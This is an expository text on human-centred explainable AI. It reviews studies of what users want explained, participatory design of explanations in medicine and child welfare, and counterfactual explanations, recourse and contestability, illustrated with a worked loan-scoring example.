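Several of the officer's questions would be worth answering before the first applicant arrives. Winter, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI model's predictions for prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know in advance about the model's strengths and limitations, its point of view, and what its developers had designed it to do best. They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion, such as the standards those colleagues apply and how these fit with their own.

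The pathologists used "point of view" to mean, among other things, whose diagnoses the model had learned from and whether it tended to grade cancers too severely or too leniently. An officer might similarly ask whether the lender set the pass mark of 6 mainly to avoid defaults or to win more customers. Neither the pathologists nor the officer could learn these things from feature attributions.

Google researchers then tried to write an introduction to the assistant that covered what the pathologists had asked for. In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) report that the developers could not at first answer some of the pathologists' questions. For example, pathologists wanted to know how the model handled particular kinds of difficult tissue, but nobody had labelled those kinds in the data. The team later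 added such labels, mainly because the model had stopped improving. They could then improve the model and describe its weaknesses. The team also found that the model's objectives did not match pathologists' needs, so they retrained it on cases that pathologists find tricky.

Even when the team had accuracy figures, they were not enough, because pathologists didn't know how their own accuracy compared. The team found that the model was particularly good at telling the two lowest grade groups apart and could help pathologists avoid placing a cancer in the second group when it belonged in the first. It therefore advised pathologists who were unsure between the two to consider the assistant's suggestion carefully if the assistant suggested the first. Twenty pathologists later used the assistant in a study, and in their feedback they described this advice as the most useful part of the introduction.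 They graded more accurately and faster with the assistant than without it, but because they all received the introduction, the study can't show how much it contributed.

These results seem to conflict with the IBM interviews, in which practitioners repeatedly ranked performance at the bottom of users' concerns. But the practitioners were mostly doubtful about percentages, and many thought users needed to know a system's limitations. The doctors, nurses and pathologists who spoke for themselves wanted much the same information. A designer who heard only that users didn't care about performance could easily leave that information out.

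### How an AI background changes the reading

Two people who ask the same question can take different things from the same answer. In *The Who in XAI* (2024), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no background in AI or programming. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots fetching supplies. The robots moved identically and differed only in what they displayed. One gave a reason for each move in ordinary language, another only announced the move ("I will move right"), and the third displayed unlabelled numbers, which were the learning algorithm's estimates of how good each available move was.

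Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how intelligent and how understandable they were. Overall, the robot that gave reasons came first and the one that displayed numbers came last. But the AI students rated the latter as more intelligent than the robot that announced its moves, although they found it harder to understand. Many thought they could use the numbers to find faults, though the numbers showed only which move the algorithm rated highest, not why. Some participants without an AI background also took the numbers as a sign of intelligence. "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent," one wrote. The group without an AI background also found the plain announcements reassuring, because they confirmed that the robot was doing what it said.

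As in the *Frogger* study, a network that imitated human reasons produced the most popular explanations, although only the numbers came directly from the process that chose each move. Unlabelled numbers are a poor explanation, and labels might have changed the result.

Ehsan and colleagues matched the groups fairly well on age and education, but students at one university may differ from online workers in other ways. The study also measured impressions of robots in an invented emergency, not decisions. Even so, it casts doubt on asking people which explanation they find most intelligent or trustworthy. A lender's analyst might like a table of attributions because it looks useful for debugging, while a loan officer might be impressed because it looks too technical to question. Both might rate it highly without noticing an error in it.

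### Questions people don't think to ask

In the hospital project, each person asked between three and 12 questions, and people with more experience of AI asked more questions on a wider range of subjects. The participant who asked 12 had worked extensively with AI and asked 22% of all the questions. The team set its priorities by counting questions, which gives the most weight to the people who already know most about AI. Counting the people who raised each subject would reduce this bias, but would still leave out subjects that nobody raised.

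Liao and colleagues suggest showing people the question bank as a checklist when a team has little access to users. However, people tend to say yes when offered an explanation. Klünder (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, describes this as a "why-not mentality", in which people agree because they see no downside. Yet explanations take up attention and can make software harder to use.

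Asking people an open question before showing them a list of explanation types may draw out more of their needs. Klünder studied what employees of a German IT consultancy needed explained in their personnel software, using two focus groups, 18 interviews and a survey with 188 usable responses. Some participants saw the list from the start, while others answered freely first and saw it afterwards. Answering freely first produced more needs, and more varied ones. Interviews in that group were also longer, averaging about 16 minutes against 12, which may account for some of the difference. A longer list of needs is not necessarily better, particularly if people add some needs by agreeing to whatever they are shown. Across the methods, interviews yielded the most distinct needs for the time spent, while the survey collected the most needs overall but with a lot of repetition.

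People also ask better questions when they have something specific to ask about. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) showed 17 people videos of real drives, including crashes and near misses, and told them the car was driving itself. A researcher posing as the car answered more than 300 questions from them, including challenges to the car's decisions and questions about what such cars can do in general. In a second study with 83 people, participants who read an explanation of the car's decisions and then asked questions understood the decisions better than those who could only ask questions, possibly because the explanation gave them something specific to ask about. A lender could similarly show applicants a draft refusal letter before asking what is missing.

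### Liking an explanation and benefiting from it

Even people who have seen several explanations may not choose the one that helps them most. In an experiment reported in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), participants received explanations in words, as maps of important features or as decision trees. They liked the decision trees least and took longest over them, but made fewer consecutive mistakes with them than with the other two. They liked the explanations in words most, and these also did best on most other measures, so preference was a fairly good guide. But a designer who relied on it alone would have dropped the format that best prevented consecutive mistakes.

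People's reasons for preferring an explanation can be more useful than the preference itself. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) covers several kinds of algorithmic decision. Of its 698 participants, 135 (19.3%) liked or disliked an explanation because it mentioned a factor they considered essential or irrelevant to the decision. Some seemed to prefer explanations that matched their existing beliefs, and some objected to those that mentioned demographic factors.

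An objection of that kind may be about the model rather than the letter. Applicants might give a letter better ratings if it left out years in the job, but they would no longer know to object to the model's use of that factor.

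## Designing explanations together with the people who will use them

Designers can ask people what they want to know and still decide for themselves how to use the answers. Researchers have tried participatory design of explanations with users of a fitness app, with doctors and nurses, and with social workers who screen reports of child abuse. Participants' say in the decisions varied considerably, and in one project they did little more than fill in questionnaires.

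### A process in five stages

In *Bringing Transparency Design into Practice*, Eiband, Schneider and colleagues (2018) describe a process they developed with the company behind a commercial fitness app. The app produced a personal training plan from details such as the user's weight, goals and past performance, but didn't show how it arrived at the plan. Some users finished a week's workouts in one day because a session looked too easy and they didn't know why.

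The process compares mental models, the pictures of a system that people form through experience with it. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) separates functional models, which cover what a system is for and how to use it, from structural models, which cover how and why it works. A loan officer who knows only that a score of 5 means a refusal has a functional model. Learning that the score depends on income, debt and years in the job would give the officer at least part of a structural model.

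In the first stage, the developers set out the algorithm's main steps and inputs as an ideally informed user would understand them. In the second, the researchers find out what users actually believe. Eiband and colleagues asked users of the app to recall times when it had worked notably well or badly, and to draw how they thought it worked. The drawings revealed misconceptions. Such interviews are often difficult because many people don't use words like "algorithm", and talking about one familiar product made this easier. The researchers then combined the users' beliefs into a single account and noted where it differed from the developers'.

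In the third stage, users choose the missing information they find most relevant, interesting and helpful, in as much detail as they want. The team adds these choices to what users already know to form the target mental model, which is what a user of the finished design should understand. In the fourth stage, the team builds a prototype, which must follow the company's design rules and fit the explanation into the app's existing screens. In the fifth, the researchers ask people who have tried the prototype how they think the system works, and compare the answers with the target. If the two differ, the team goes back to prototyping.

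A lender could go through the same stages with its loan officers. The details in the last column are invented.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | At the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert mental model | The analysts' knowledge of the formula | A short, correct account of it | Three inputs, three weights and a pass mark of 6 |
| User mental model | Interviews with officers, and their drawings | The officers' combined account, with its errors marked | Officers think that missed card payments lower the score |
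| Target mental model | The differences between the two accounts | The points that officers choose to add | Missed payments don't count, and neither do reasons for changing jobs |
| Prototyping | The target, the lender's design rules and its existing screens | A series of draft screens | A panel beside the score lists what the formula includes and leaves out |
| Evaluation | Officers who have used the latest draft | Their new account, to compare with the target | Two officers still think missed payments count, so the team redraws the panel |

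The last stage tests what officers understand rather than whether they like the panel. In *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025) similarly measured the accuracy of people's mental models separately from their satisfaction. Their online experiment with 293 people compared written and graphic explanations in a weather app and a sleep tracker. The lender may need several rounds, because people often keep a mental model even when they know of evidence against it.

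Users have the most influence in the third stage, but accounts of that stage differ slightly. When Eiband and colleagues ran it, users made the selection. *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?* (2022), a review that covers their process, describes the target as combining what users and experts both consider relevant. At the lender, the review's version could give the analysts a veto. If officers wanted to know how often the score was wrong but the analysts preferred not to discuss it, the panel might leave that information out.

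The process also assumes that the experts are right about the system and that the system stays the same. Eiband and colleagues treated the app's behaviour as fixed, although such products change as new data come in. Participants also shape only the explanation. Officers who object that the formula ignores people's reasons for changing jobs can have this noted in the explanation, but the process has no stage at which they can ask for a different formula.

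### Recruiting people and getting useful answers

Projects that need more of each participant's time can usually include fewer participants. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county investigates. The county was introducing a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them. The score comes from a regression model, trained on 461 inputs, that predicts how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years.

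Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, met twice with six paediatricians from one region of the Netherlands to design explanations for a system that suggests diagnoses in children. The paediatricians had an average of almost 19 years' experience. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2023), in *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, recruited 45 healthcare providers through an online platform and analysed the results of 41, including 26 nurses and 11 doctors. This sample is large enough for statistics, but each person took part in only one online experiment and could not discuss the design with the researchers.

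People find it hard to say what they want to know about a model they have never used. Zytek and colleagues first spent two days watching the screeners work without the score. They then gave three teams the score alone for seven to nine real past reports each, and asked how they had used it. One team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately, and wanted to know how the model had reached it. The screeners could say this because they had just tried to use the score to make a decision.

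Schoonderwoerd and colleagues had no working system to show, so they used a scenario. With an experienced paediatrician, they invented a seven-year-old girl called Miriam and wrote a report of a conversation with her and her mother, along with fictional questionnaires from her mother and teacher. All six paediatricians in the study diagnosed ADHD. The researchers then asked what the paediatricians would want to know if the system had also suggested ADHD, and if it had instead found nothing abnormal. A scenario lets researchers give every participant the same case and choose whether the system's finding matches the participant's diagnosis. But one girl with fairly clear symptoms can't represent the range of cases that paediatricians see.

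For each version, the paediatricians rated 20 pieces of information that the system could provide, such as its certainty or the evidence against its diagnosis. The ratings did little to narrow the list, because four-fifths of the median ratings were above the middle of the scale and every item got the top rating from at least one person. Klünder warns that people may agree to an explanation because they see no harm in it, and that may have happened here.

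Card sorting is one way to force a choice. Participants get a card for each piece of information and group the cards or rank them by importance. Given 20 cards and a sheet with room for five, the paediatricians would have had to leave out 15. The lender could do the same with the contents of its refusal letter and listen to the officers argue about which cards to drop.

Prototypes are better for finding out how an explanation would fit into somebody's work, and they can be as rough as the printers' cardboard equipment in the UTOPIA project. Zytek and colleagues made detailed mock-ups of five screens, and the screeners rejected the one that showed similar past cases. Some had said in the earlier interviews that they would like to see such cases. But when the screeners saw the screen, they pointed out that their profession discourages decisions based on apparently similar cases, because these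 can lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. They objected to the idea rather than the layout, so a pencil sketch would probably have prompted the same objection.

A researcher can also play the part of a system that doesn't exist yet. Molaei and colleagues, for example, had someone answer questions as a self-driving car. This works well for conversations, where designers can't prepare every answer in advance. But a person can easily answer questions that the real system could not. If a loan officer asks why debt counts for more than income, a researcher who knows about lending might give a sensible answer, although the formula contains only the weights.

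### What participants changed

In Sibyl, the tool built by Zytek and colleagues, the display that the screeners liked best used SHAP to list the inputs that had raised or lowered a child's score. Panigutti and colleagues' system, Doctor XAI, explains a neural network that predicts a patient's next diagnoses from those made at earlier hospital visits. In both projects, participants' comments led to changes that the designers had not thought of.

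| Tool | First version | Participants' complaint | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibyl | More than 400 factors | Too many to read | Ten factors, with a button for the rest |
| Sibyl | "Child has siblings: false" | True and false are hard to interpret | "Child does not have siblings" |
| Sibyl | Age as a number and again as several yes-or-no factors | Unclear whether changing one factor would change the others | Related factors combined into one |
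| Doctor XAI | The whole medical history on one screen | Too much information, which slowed decisions | One sentence first, and the history on request |
| Doctor XAI | Diagnosis codes such as 413.9 | Confusing | Names of diseases, with codes only when the mouse is over a diagnosis |

The screeners' vocabulary also changed the design. Machine learning engineers call an input that raises a score a "positive contribution", but here a higher score means greater risk to a child. Zytek and colleagues therefore used the screeners' own terms, "risk factors" and "protective factors". The screeners already listed the two side by side in their work, so the researchers added a view that did the same.

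The county's model is a regression, so it adds up weighted inputs much as the lender's formula does, and someone trained in statistics could follow it. The screeners still found parts of the explanation baffling. One saw that missing dates of birth for two parents had lowered a child's score considerably, and couldn't see why missing dates would protect anyone. Rudin's advice to replace black boxes would have made little difference here, because the county's model wasn't a black box. Zytek and colleagues conclude that for people like the screeners, understandable inputs may matter more than a simple model.

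Participants may also want designers to remove a strange factor like the missing dates, but the model did use it, and a screener who can see it has good reason to distrust the score. Removing it would make the explanation more plausible but less faithful to the model. Changing "false" to "does not have siblings" is safe because it only makes the wording clearer. Adding together the contributions of several age factors is also safe, because SHAP values are designed to be added.

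In Schoonderwoerd and colleagues' project, the researchers drew all the designs. They used earlier research and advice from colleagues to turn the 20 pieces of information into 12 example screens. In a second session, the same six paediatricians rated each screen on questions such as whether it was understandable. This is usually defined as human-centred design rather than participatory design, because the paediatricians gave opinions and the researchers made the decisions. Doctor XAI is not very different, although Panigutti and colleagues call their work co-design. Providers commented on the first version, and the team decided how to respond. The screeners in Colorado probably had the most influence of the three groups, since their objections kept an entire screen out of the decision-making tool.

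None of the three groups included the people whose cases the systems assess. Parents might have had views on which facts count as risk factors.

### Requests that the model can't meet

The screeners asked what could change about a child to reduce the risk. Zytek and colleagues built a screen called the sandbox, where a user could alter up to four factors and see the new score. But the model had learned correlations, not causes. Suppose a child's score is higher when the family receives benefits. A screener could lower the score by switching that factor off in the sandbox, but stopping the family's benefits would be unlikely to make the child safer. The screeners worried that users would treat the sandbox's results as advice. They thought it might be more useful to supervisors reviewing past decisions.

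The same kind of screen would cause fewer problems at the lender. Applicants who ask what would happen if they paid off $10,000 of debt want to know how their score would change, because the score determines whether they get the loan, and the formula gives an exact answer. Screeners want to know what will happen to the child, which the score predicts only roughly. Workshop participants may therefore reasonably ask for a kind of explanation that works elsewhere but would be misleading for the decision at hand.

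One healthcare provider who tried Doctor XAI wanted to see the time between hospital visits, and another wanted age, weight and family history. The neural network made its predictions from the sequence of diagnoses and did not use the time between visits. Panigutti and colleagues could have displayed the dates, but they couldn't truthfully have given them as a reason for the prediction. The redesigned version shows basic facts about the patient before it gives the explanation. These facts are useful background, but a doctor could easily assume that the predicted risk takes them into account.

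Panigutti and colleagues left users out of the first stage of development because they considered the method for extracting explanations too technical. By the time anyone asked about the dates, the team had chosen a network that didn't use them. The team could have asked a few nurses earlier which facts they look at when they judge a patient's risk of a heart attack, and the nurses wouldn't have needed to understand neural networks to answer.

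Developers sometimes say that an explanation is impossible when it is only difficult or expensive. TrainAsONE, which makes a running app, tells customers in *Why can't I see the reason for a specific workout* that each workout results from a calculation across thousands of factors, with no single rule to point to, and that predictive accuracy and interpretability inherently trade off. Rudin rejects that last claim for many kinds of data. Even without a single rule, a company could report which inputs most affected a workout, or what change would have led to a harder one. Participants can't tell whether a refusal like this is justified, so a workshop needs an engineer who can say what each request would take.

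Participants also need help to imagine what a model could do. *Designerly Understanding* (2023) describes professional designers planning products around an AI model. They used written descriptions and examples of inputs and outputs to work out its capabilities, and one tried out examples to judge how reliably it would perform in different designs. Even these designers found it hard to work out how a model's capabilities could benefit a user. Loan officers would probably need more help. The lender could let them enter past applicants' details and watch the score change, then ask what they would want on the screen.

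### Small groups and other workplaces

A project with six participants can uncover problems but can't establish how common they are. One of the Dutch paediatricians consistently valued explanations of the form "if this had been different, the diagnosis would have been different", while another gave them little importance, and six people are too few to show which view is more typical of paediatricians. In the second session, one person didn't understand the screen that offered such explanations, and another didn't understand a table of how often the system had been right and wrong in similar cases. All six had rated the table as important, so the designers at least learned that the information was worth presenting better.

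Teams sometimes use stand-ins to save specialists' time. Before the screeners tested Sibyl, Zytek and colleagues tried it on 12 data scientists and social scientists with no experience of child welfare. The stand-ins judged the interface much as the 13 screeners later did, finding the list of factors helpful in 90.7% of the cases they assessed, compared with 91.8% for the screeners. But the stand-ins said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One stand-in wrote that they had no idea what was going on in a case and so deferred to the model completely. A lender could reasonably ask its office staff whether a panel is legible, but it would learn little from their behaviour about when a loan officer would override the score.

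A design that suits one profession may be wrong for another. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues wrote their 12 designs as patterns for other teams to reuse. One, which compares a patient with similar patients, was the only design that all six paediatricians agreed would improve their decisions. The Colorado screeners rejected a similar screen. Doctors learn from comparable cases, but the screeners' profession warns against relying on them. Arya and colleagues suggest showing loan officers similar past applicants, which could raise the same objection. If earlier officers had unfairly refused people from one neighbourhood, their decisions would look like a reason to refuse the next applicant from there.

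Eiband and colleagues' design process seems to transfer better than the designs it produced. Other researchers have used its stages to design explanations for self-driving cars, where the screens and users' beliefs have little in common with those of a fitness app.

### Whether participation makes explanations better

Panigutti and colleagues measured the effect of their first version most carefully. Each healthcare provider estimated a patient's chance of having a heart attack in the near future, saw the system's suggestion, and then gave a second estimate. They did this for two patients, once with an explanation and once without. The researchers calculated the weight of advice:

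weight of advice = |second estimate − first estimate| ÷ |system's suggestion − first estimate|

A score of 0 means the person ignored the suggestion, and a score of 1 means they adopted it completely. The system's suggestion counted as 100% for every patient, so a nurse who moved from 40% to 60% would score 20 ÷ 60, or about 0.33. That was the median score with an explanation. Without one, the median was 0.12, at which the same nurse would have moved only to about 47%.

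The explanation clearly influenced people, but their stated trust in the system, their confidence and their intention to use it did not differ significantly between the two versions. The researchers had also chosen only patients for whom the system was right, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation would have made people follow bad advice as well.

All of this concerns the version the team designed before hearing from any healthcare providers. Ten members of the research team compared that version with the redesigned one, using standard guidelines for usable software, and generally preferred the redesign. They had no medical background, and one found the terms too technical. Their preference is weak evidence that nurses would find the new version easier to use, and no evidence about whether they would estimate risk more accurately.

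The other two projects relied on what participants said about the designs. The paediatricians rated the screens without using them to diagnose a series of patients, and Schoonderwoerd and colleagues say that measuring the real effects would require objective tests. The 13 screeners completed 73 case assessments, but Sibyl displayed synthetic data, so there were no true outcomes to check their decisions against. The most common reason they gave for trusting the model was that its score agreed with their own judgement. A list of factors that mostly reassures people who already agree with the score would be popular but might not improve their decisions.

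The sandbox is another reason to be careful about relying only on what participants say they want in interviews. Screeners had asked for "what if" explanations, but when they tested the sandbox, they found it helpful in only 16.4% of cases. Zytek and colleagues suggest that the screeners may not have had time to use it, or may have had no particular question to try.

None of the three projects compared the real decisions users made with jointly designed explanations and with explanations designed by experts alone. Their best evidence for participation is more modest. Zytek and colleagues had expected the screen of similar cases to build trust and ease ethical concerns, but the screeners recognised it as a likely source of bad decisions because of a professional rule that the researchers, despite their expertise in explanations, didn't know.

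A fair comparison would not be hard to set up at the lender. One team could design a panel with the loan officers, and another could design one from the research literature. Both would have the same formula, budget and deadline. Officers who had worked with neither team would then use one of the two panels to assess past applicants with known repayment records, including some for whom the score had been wrong.

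## Explanations for changing or contesting a decision

Most participants in those projects were making decisions about other people. A refused loan applicant has different uses for an explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes counterfactual explanations for three purposes: understanding the decision, finding grounds to contest it, and learning what would have to change to get a different result. These explanations work best as advice on what to change, although that advice can fail. They are less useful to an applicant who thinks the lender's decision was wrong.

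### Finding the smallest change

In Wachter and colleagues' example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. This explains how the decision depends on the applicant's income, but not how the model works internally. A lender can therefore explain a neural network's decision in this way without disclosing the network.

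To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an altered version of the person's data that gets the desired output and differs as little as possible from the real data. It solves

min over x′, max over λ, of λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is the altered data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the desired output. The first term grows as the model's output gets further from the desired output, and the second, d, grows as the altered data get further from the real data. The number λ sets how much weight the first term gets. In practice, the program repeats the search with increasing values of λ until the output is close enough to the desired one.

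The distance d has to put dollars and years on one scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results. The MAD is the typical gap between one person's value and the median. A change therefore counts for less on an input where people vary a lot.

The refused applicant in the lending example earns $50,000, owes $20,000, has been in the job for a year and scores 5, one point short of approval. Suppose the MADs among the lender's past applicants are $20,000 for income, $10,000 for debt and two years for time in the job.

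| Change that gains one point | Typical variation (MAD) | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 more income | $20,000 | 0.25 |
| About $3,300 less debt | $10,000 | 0.33 |
| One more year in the job | Two years | 0.50 |

The program would choose income. With λ at 0.1 it would change nothing, because the penalty for missing the target by a point would be smaller than the penalty for moving. With λ at 1 it would add $4,375 and reach a score of 5.875, and with λ at 10 it would reach 5.99. As λ rises further, the increase approaches $5,000.

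The counterfactual changes only one input because the distance measure adds up absolute differences, which favours explanations that change few inputs. If the lender had squared the differences without rescaling them, the closest approved applicant would earn about $1,400 more, owe about $2,100 less and have been in the job 26 days longer. That counterfactual is also correct, but it would seem strange in a letter to the applicant.

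The lender could do all this by hand with a three-term formula, but the search is meant for models that nobody can solve on paper. Wachter and colleagues ran it on small neural networks. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) lists later versions for other models, including random forests, which combine many decision trees.

### Why the largest attribution may be the wrong place to start

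The attributions for this applicant rank debt first, at −3, while the closest counterfactual changes income. The attributions compare the applicant with the average applicant, so they are little help in finding the easiest way to gain a point.

The difference is larger if the lender adds its 4-point penalty for people who owe more than $10,000 and have spent less than two years in the job. The applicant then scores 1, and the attributions are −2 for income, −5 for debt and −4 for time in the job. Another year in the job would raise the score to 6, because it would add a point and remove the whole penalty, even though the attributions make the case look hopeless, with serious problems in both debt and time in the job. If only income changed, the applicant would need to earn another $25,000.

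American lenders already have to choose between these two kinds of explanation. US credit law requires them to give refused applicants specific reasons, in practice no more than four. According to Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan's *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), official guidance suggests picking the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed. If the comparison is with all applicants, this amounts to ranking the attributions, so the letter would start with debt. The lender wouldn't have to say how much less debt would be enough. The guidance even lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

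Barocas and colleagues don't think counterfactuals should simply replace these reasons. People may deserve to know what counted most against them, even if they can do nothing about it. A counterfactual chosen for being easy to act on may leave out that information.

### When good advice fails

Suppose the applicant reads that $5,000 more income would have been enough, and takes a new job that pays $5,000 more. The lender refuses again, because the extra income adds a point but starting a new job removes one, so the new score is 11 − 6 + 0 = 5. In a similar case from Barocas and colleagues, the applicant can also wait for a raise, which works better than the explanation suggests. In the lending example, a $2,500 raise after six months would be enough, because the extra time in the job adds half a point, for a score of 10.5 − 6 + 1.5 = 6.

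If a lender's letter mentions only income, the applicant may not know that the lender also counts years in the job, and so has no reason to avoid losing them.

The scale used to decide which change is "closest" also has little to do with the applicant. If incomes varied half as much among the lender's past applicants, $5,000 would have a distance of 0.5, and the program would recommend paying off debt instead, even though the applicant and the formula were the same. Barocas and colleagues make the same point with an example of two competing lenders. A year of work is equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in the other's.

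Which changes are easy depends on the person's life. Someone who can move to a much better-paid job tomorrow, and needs the money now, would want to hear about income. Someone who could get a raise only through six months of gruelling work might prefer to wait until their longer time in the job counts in their favour. Someone about to leave for an employer with better health insurance would be foolish to stay just to improve their credit score.

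The lender may also change its formula while the applicant is following the advice. Wachter and colleagues suggest that companies could agree by contract to honour a counterfactual if the person meets its terms within a set period. This would make the letter much more useful, but the lender would bear the risk that the old formula was wrong or that the economy had worsened.

Lenders also set interest rates, so approval can come with different terms. A letter explaining how to get an expensive loan is little help to a careful borrower who would accept only a cheap one, and the borrower may not realise which kind the letter describes. Barocas and colleagues worry that a lender could choose to explain how to get whichever loan brings it the most profit.

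### From facts to actions

Recourse methods try to deal with some of these problems by recommending actions. Karimi and colleagues credit Ustun and colleagues with the first step, which was to replace distance with the burden a change places on the person, and to rule out changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

Counterfactual explanations usually treat each input as something a person can change independently. In Karimi and colleagues' example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The usual counterfactuals would be a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a $10,000 raise would also add $3,000 to the balance, bringing the total to exactly $225,000 ($85,000 + 5 × $28,000).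 The raise in the usual counterfactual is $25,000, two and a half times what the applicant needs.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions. For each possible action, a causal model predicts what else would change, the lender's model scores the result, and the program picks the easiest action that leads to approval. They prove that acting directly on a counterfactual is guaranteed to work in general only when the inputs a person changes have no effect on other inputs. At the lender, the program would treat "change employer" as one action that raises income and resets years in the job to zero, and would calculate that a $5,000 raise from a new employer isn't enough.

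The lender would need to know how these things affect one another for this applicant, and it usually won't. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that full causal models are often unavailable, and cites a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without one. A later method needs only a diagram of which inputs affect which, and gives advice that works with high probability. Wachter and colleagues left out causal models because such models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. That was reasonable for a first proposal, but without a causal model their method is a weak basis for promising anyone a loan.

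### Who decides what is feasible

Even a perfect causal model can't show whether a particular person would find it easier to pay off $3,300 or to work for another year. Unless the lender asks applicants, its own staff will decide which actions are possible and how hard each one is. The hospital team that Liao and colleagues described consulted clinicians about this but not patients, who would have had to act on much of the advice.

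A lender could collect data on its applicants' health, families and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a privacy disaster. A lender that knows about an applicant's new baby could give better advice, but could also use the fact against the applicant. Unlike a lawyer, it has no duty to act in the applicant's interest.

Applicants could supply much of this knowledge themselves and keep the rest private. A group of people the lender had refused could review its list of actions before any applicant received a letter. They would probably notice quickly that changing jobs resets an applicant's time with their current employer, and they might point out that people who care for a relative can't work extra hours. But a group can't speak for everyone, because a change that is easy for one person can be impossible for another. The lender would still need to offer each applicant several options,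 or a calculator for trying out changes.

Some applicants won't foresee all the obstacles in their own lives. Lenders may also object to the calculator because, if it shows scores, anyone can work out all three weights by changing each input once. Barocas and colleagues see this as a real conflict, because the more freely people can explore a model, the less of it the company can keep secret. For a three-term formula, secrecy seems to matter much less than helping applicants. A lender with a complicated model and a serious fraud problem would have a stronger case for secrecy.

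### When the decision is wrong

Suppose the applicant paid off half the debt last month, but the lender's records still show $20,000. The correct score is 10 − 3 + 1 = 8, which is enough for the loan. The letter about earning $5,000 more would match the formula and the lender's data, but the applicant could spend a year pursuing a raise to get a loan they already qualified for. A letter listing the lender's recorded values for the three inputs would have let the applicant spot the mistake.

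Wachter and colleagues regard finding errors in personal data as an important use of counterfactuals. EU law allows people to correct inaccurate data about themselves, but on Wachter and colleagues' reading, it does not require a company to say which records mattered to a decision. There may be tens of thousands of records, and a counterfactual reduces the number to check. Treating inputs as independent leads to bad career advice, but it is sensible for finding errors because a typing mistake in the debt field doesn't alter the income field. However, a counterfactual only draws attention to the inputs it mentions, so a decision letter would need one for each input, together with the recorded values, to be useful for checking data.

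An unfair rule is harder to challenge than wrong data, which are easy to correct once somebody notices them. An experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows how much the ability to challenge a rule depends on the form of the explanation. They trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance test scores, using data known to produce models biased against black students. They then searched for counterfactuals, the changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. At first the program proposed fractional and negative values for race. When they allowed only the two actual values, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white. One black student with a test score of 28 would have been predicted an average grade if the student had scored 33.5 and been white.

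A student cannot act on an explanation that involves changing their race, but can use it as strong evidence for a complaint. A recourse method would exclude any change of race as impossible, so the student would read only about the test score. This restriction would make the advice practical but hide the reason to contest the prediction. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations of this kind can mislead people into thinking that the outcome was under their control.

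A counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the model depends on race for that person, but the model may still depend on race when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because the search may have found a smaller change to another variable. Wachter and colleagues accept that their method can't supply the statistics needed to judge whether a system is fair. An applicant who thinks that counting years in the job is unfair to young people would need to know how often the lender refuses people of different ages.

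### Designing for disagreement

Contestability is the ability of affected people to challenge a decision and have it reviewed, so it requires more than a better letter explaining the decision. In *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a contestable system is one that stays open to human intervention throughout its life and gives the people it affects a formal way to deal with those who control it. Human review is not enough under this definition if affected people can't argue with the reviewer, as when a loan officer confirms a refusal after looking only at the file.

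*Designing for Contestation* (2021) distinguishes contesting a decision from using tools that let experts question a model. Zytek and colleagues' sandbox was one such tool. A person affected by a decision may not need to use the system, but does need enough information to appeal and an appeal process that works.

People disagree about what an appeal should cover. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics. Most submitters treated contesting as something that happens after a decision rather than something to design into a system. Submitters also asked for clarity about what people can contest. This clarity is important in lending, where three applicants with the same score could have quite different complaints.

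| The complaint | What the applicant needs to see | What the lender must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| "I owe $10,000, not $20,000" | The inputs as recorded, and where they came from | Correct the record and calculate the score again |
| "I changed jobs for better pay" | A list of what the formula leaves out | Let an officer consider the new fact and override the score |
| "Years in the job is an unfair test" | The weight on that input, and refusal rates for different groups | Change the formula and look again at past refusals |

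An appeals desk that can only correct records would settle the first complaint but could not resolve the other two. The third also requires someone with authority over the formula, and an ordinary appeal may never reach that person.

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2021), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, argue that the process for contesting a decision should be designed carefully because it affects whether people consider the decision fair and how satisfied they are with it. They recommend a human-centred approach that starts from the needs of the people affected. Perceived fairness is a slightly risky target, since a polite process that never changes a decision might achieve it. A lender should also count how many appeals succeed for each of the three complaints.

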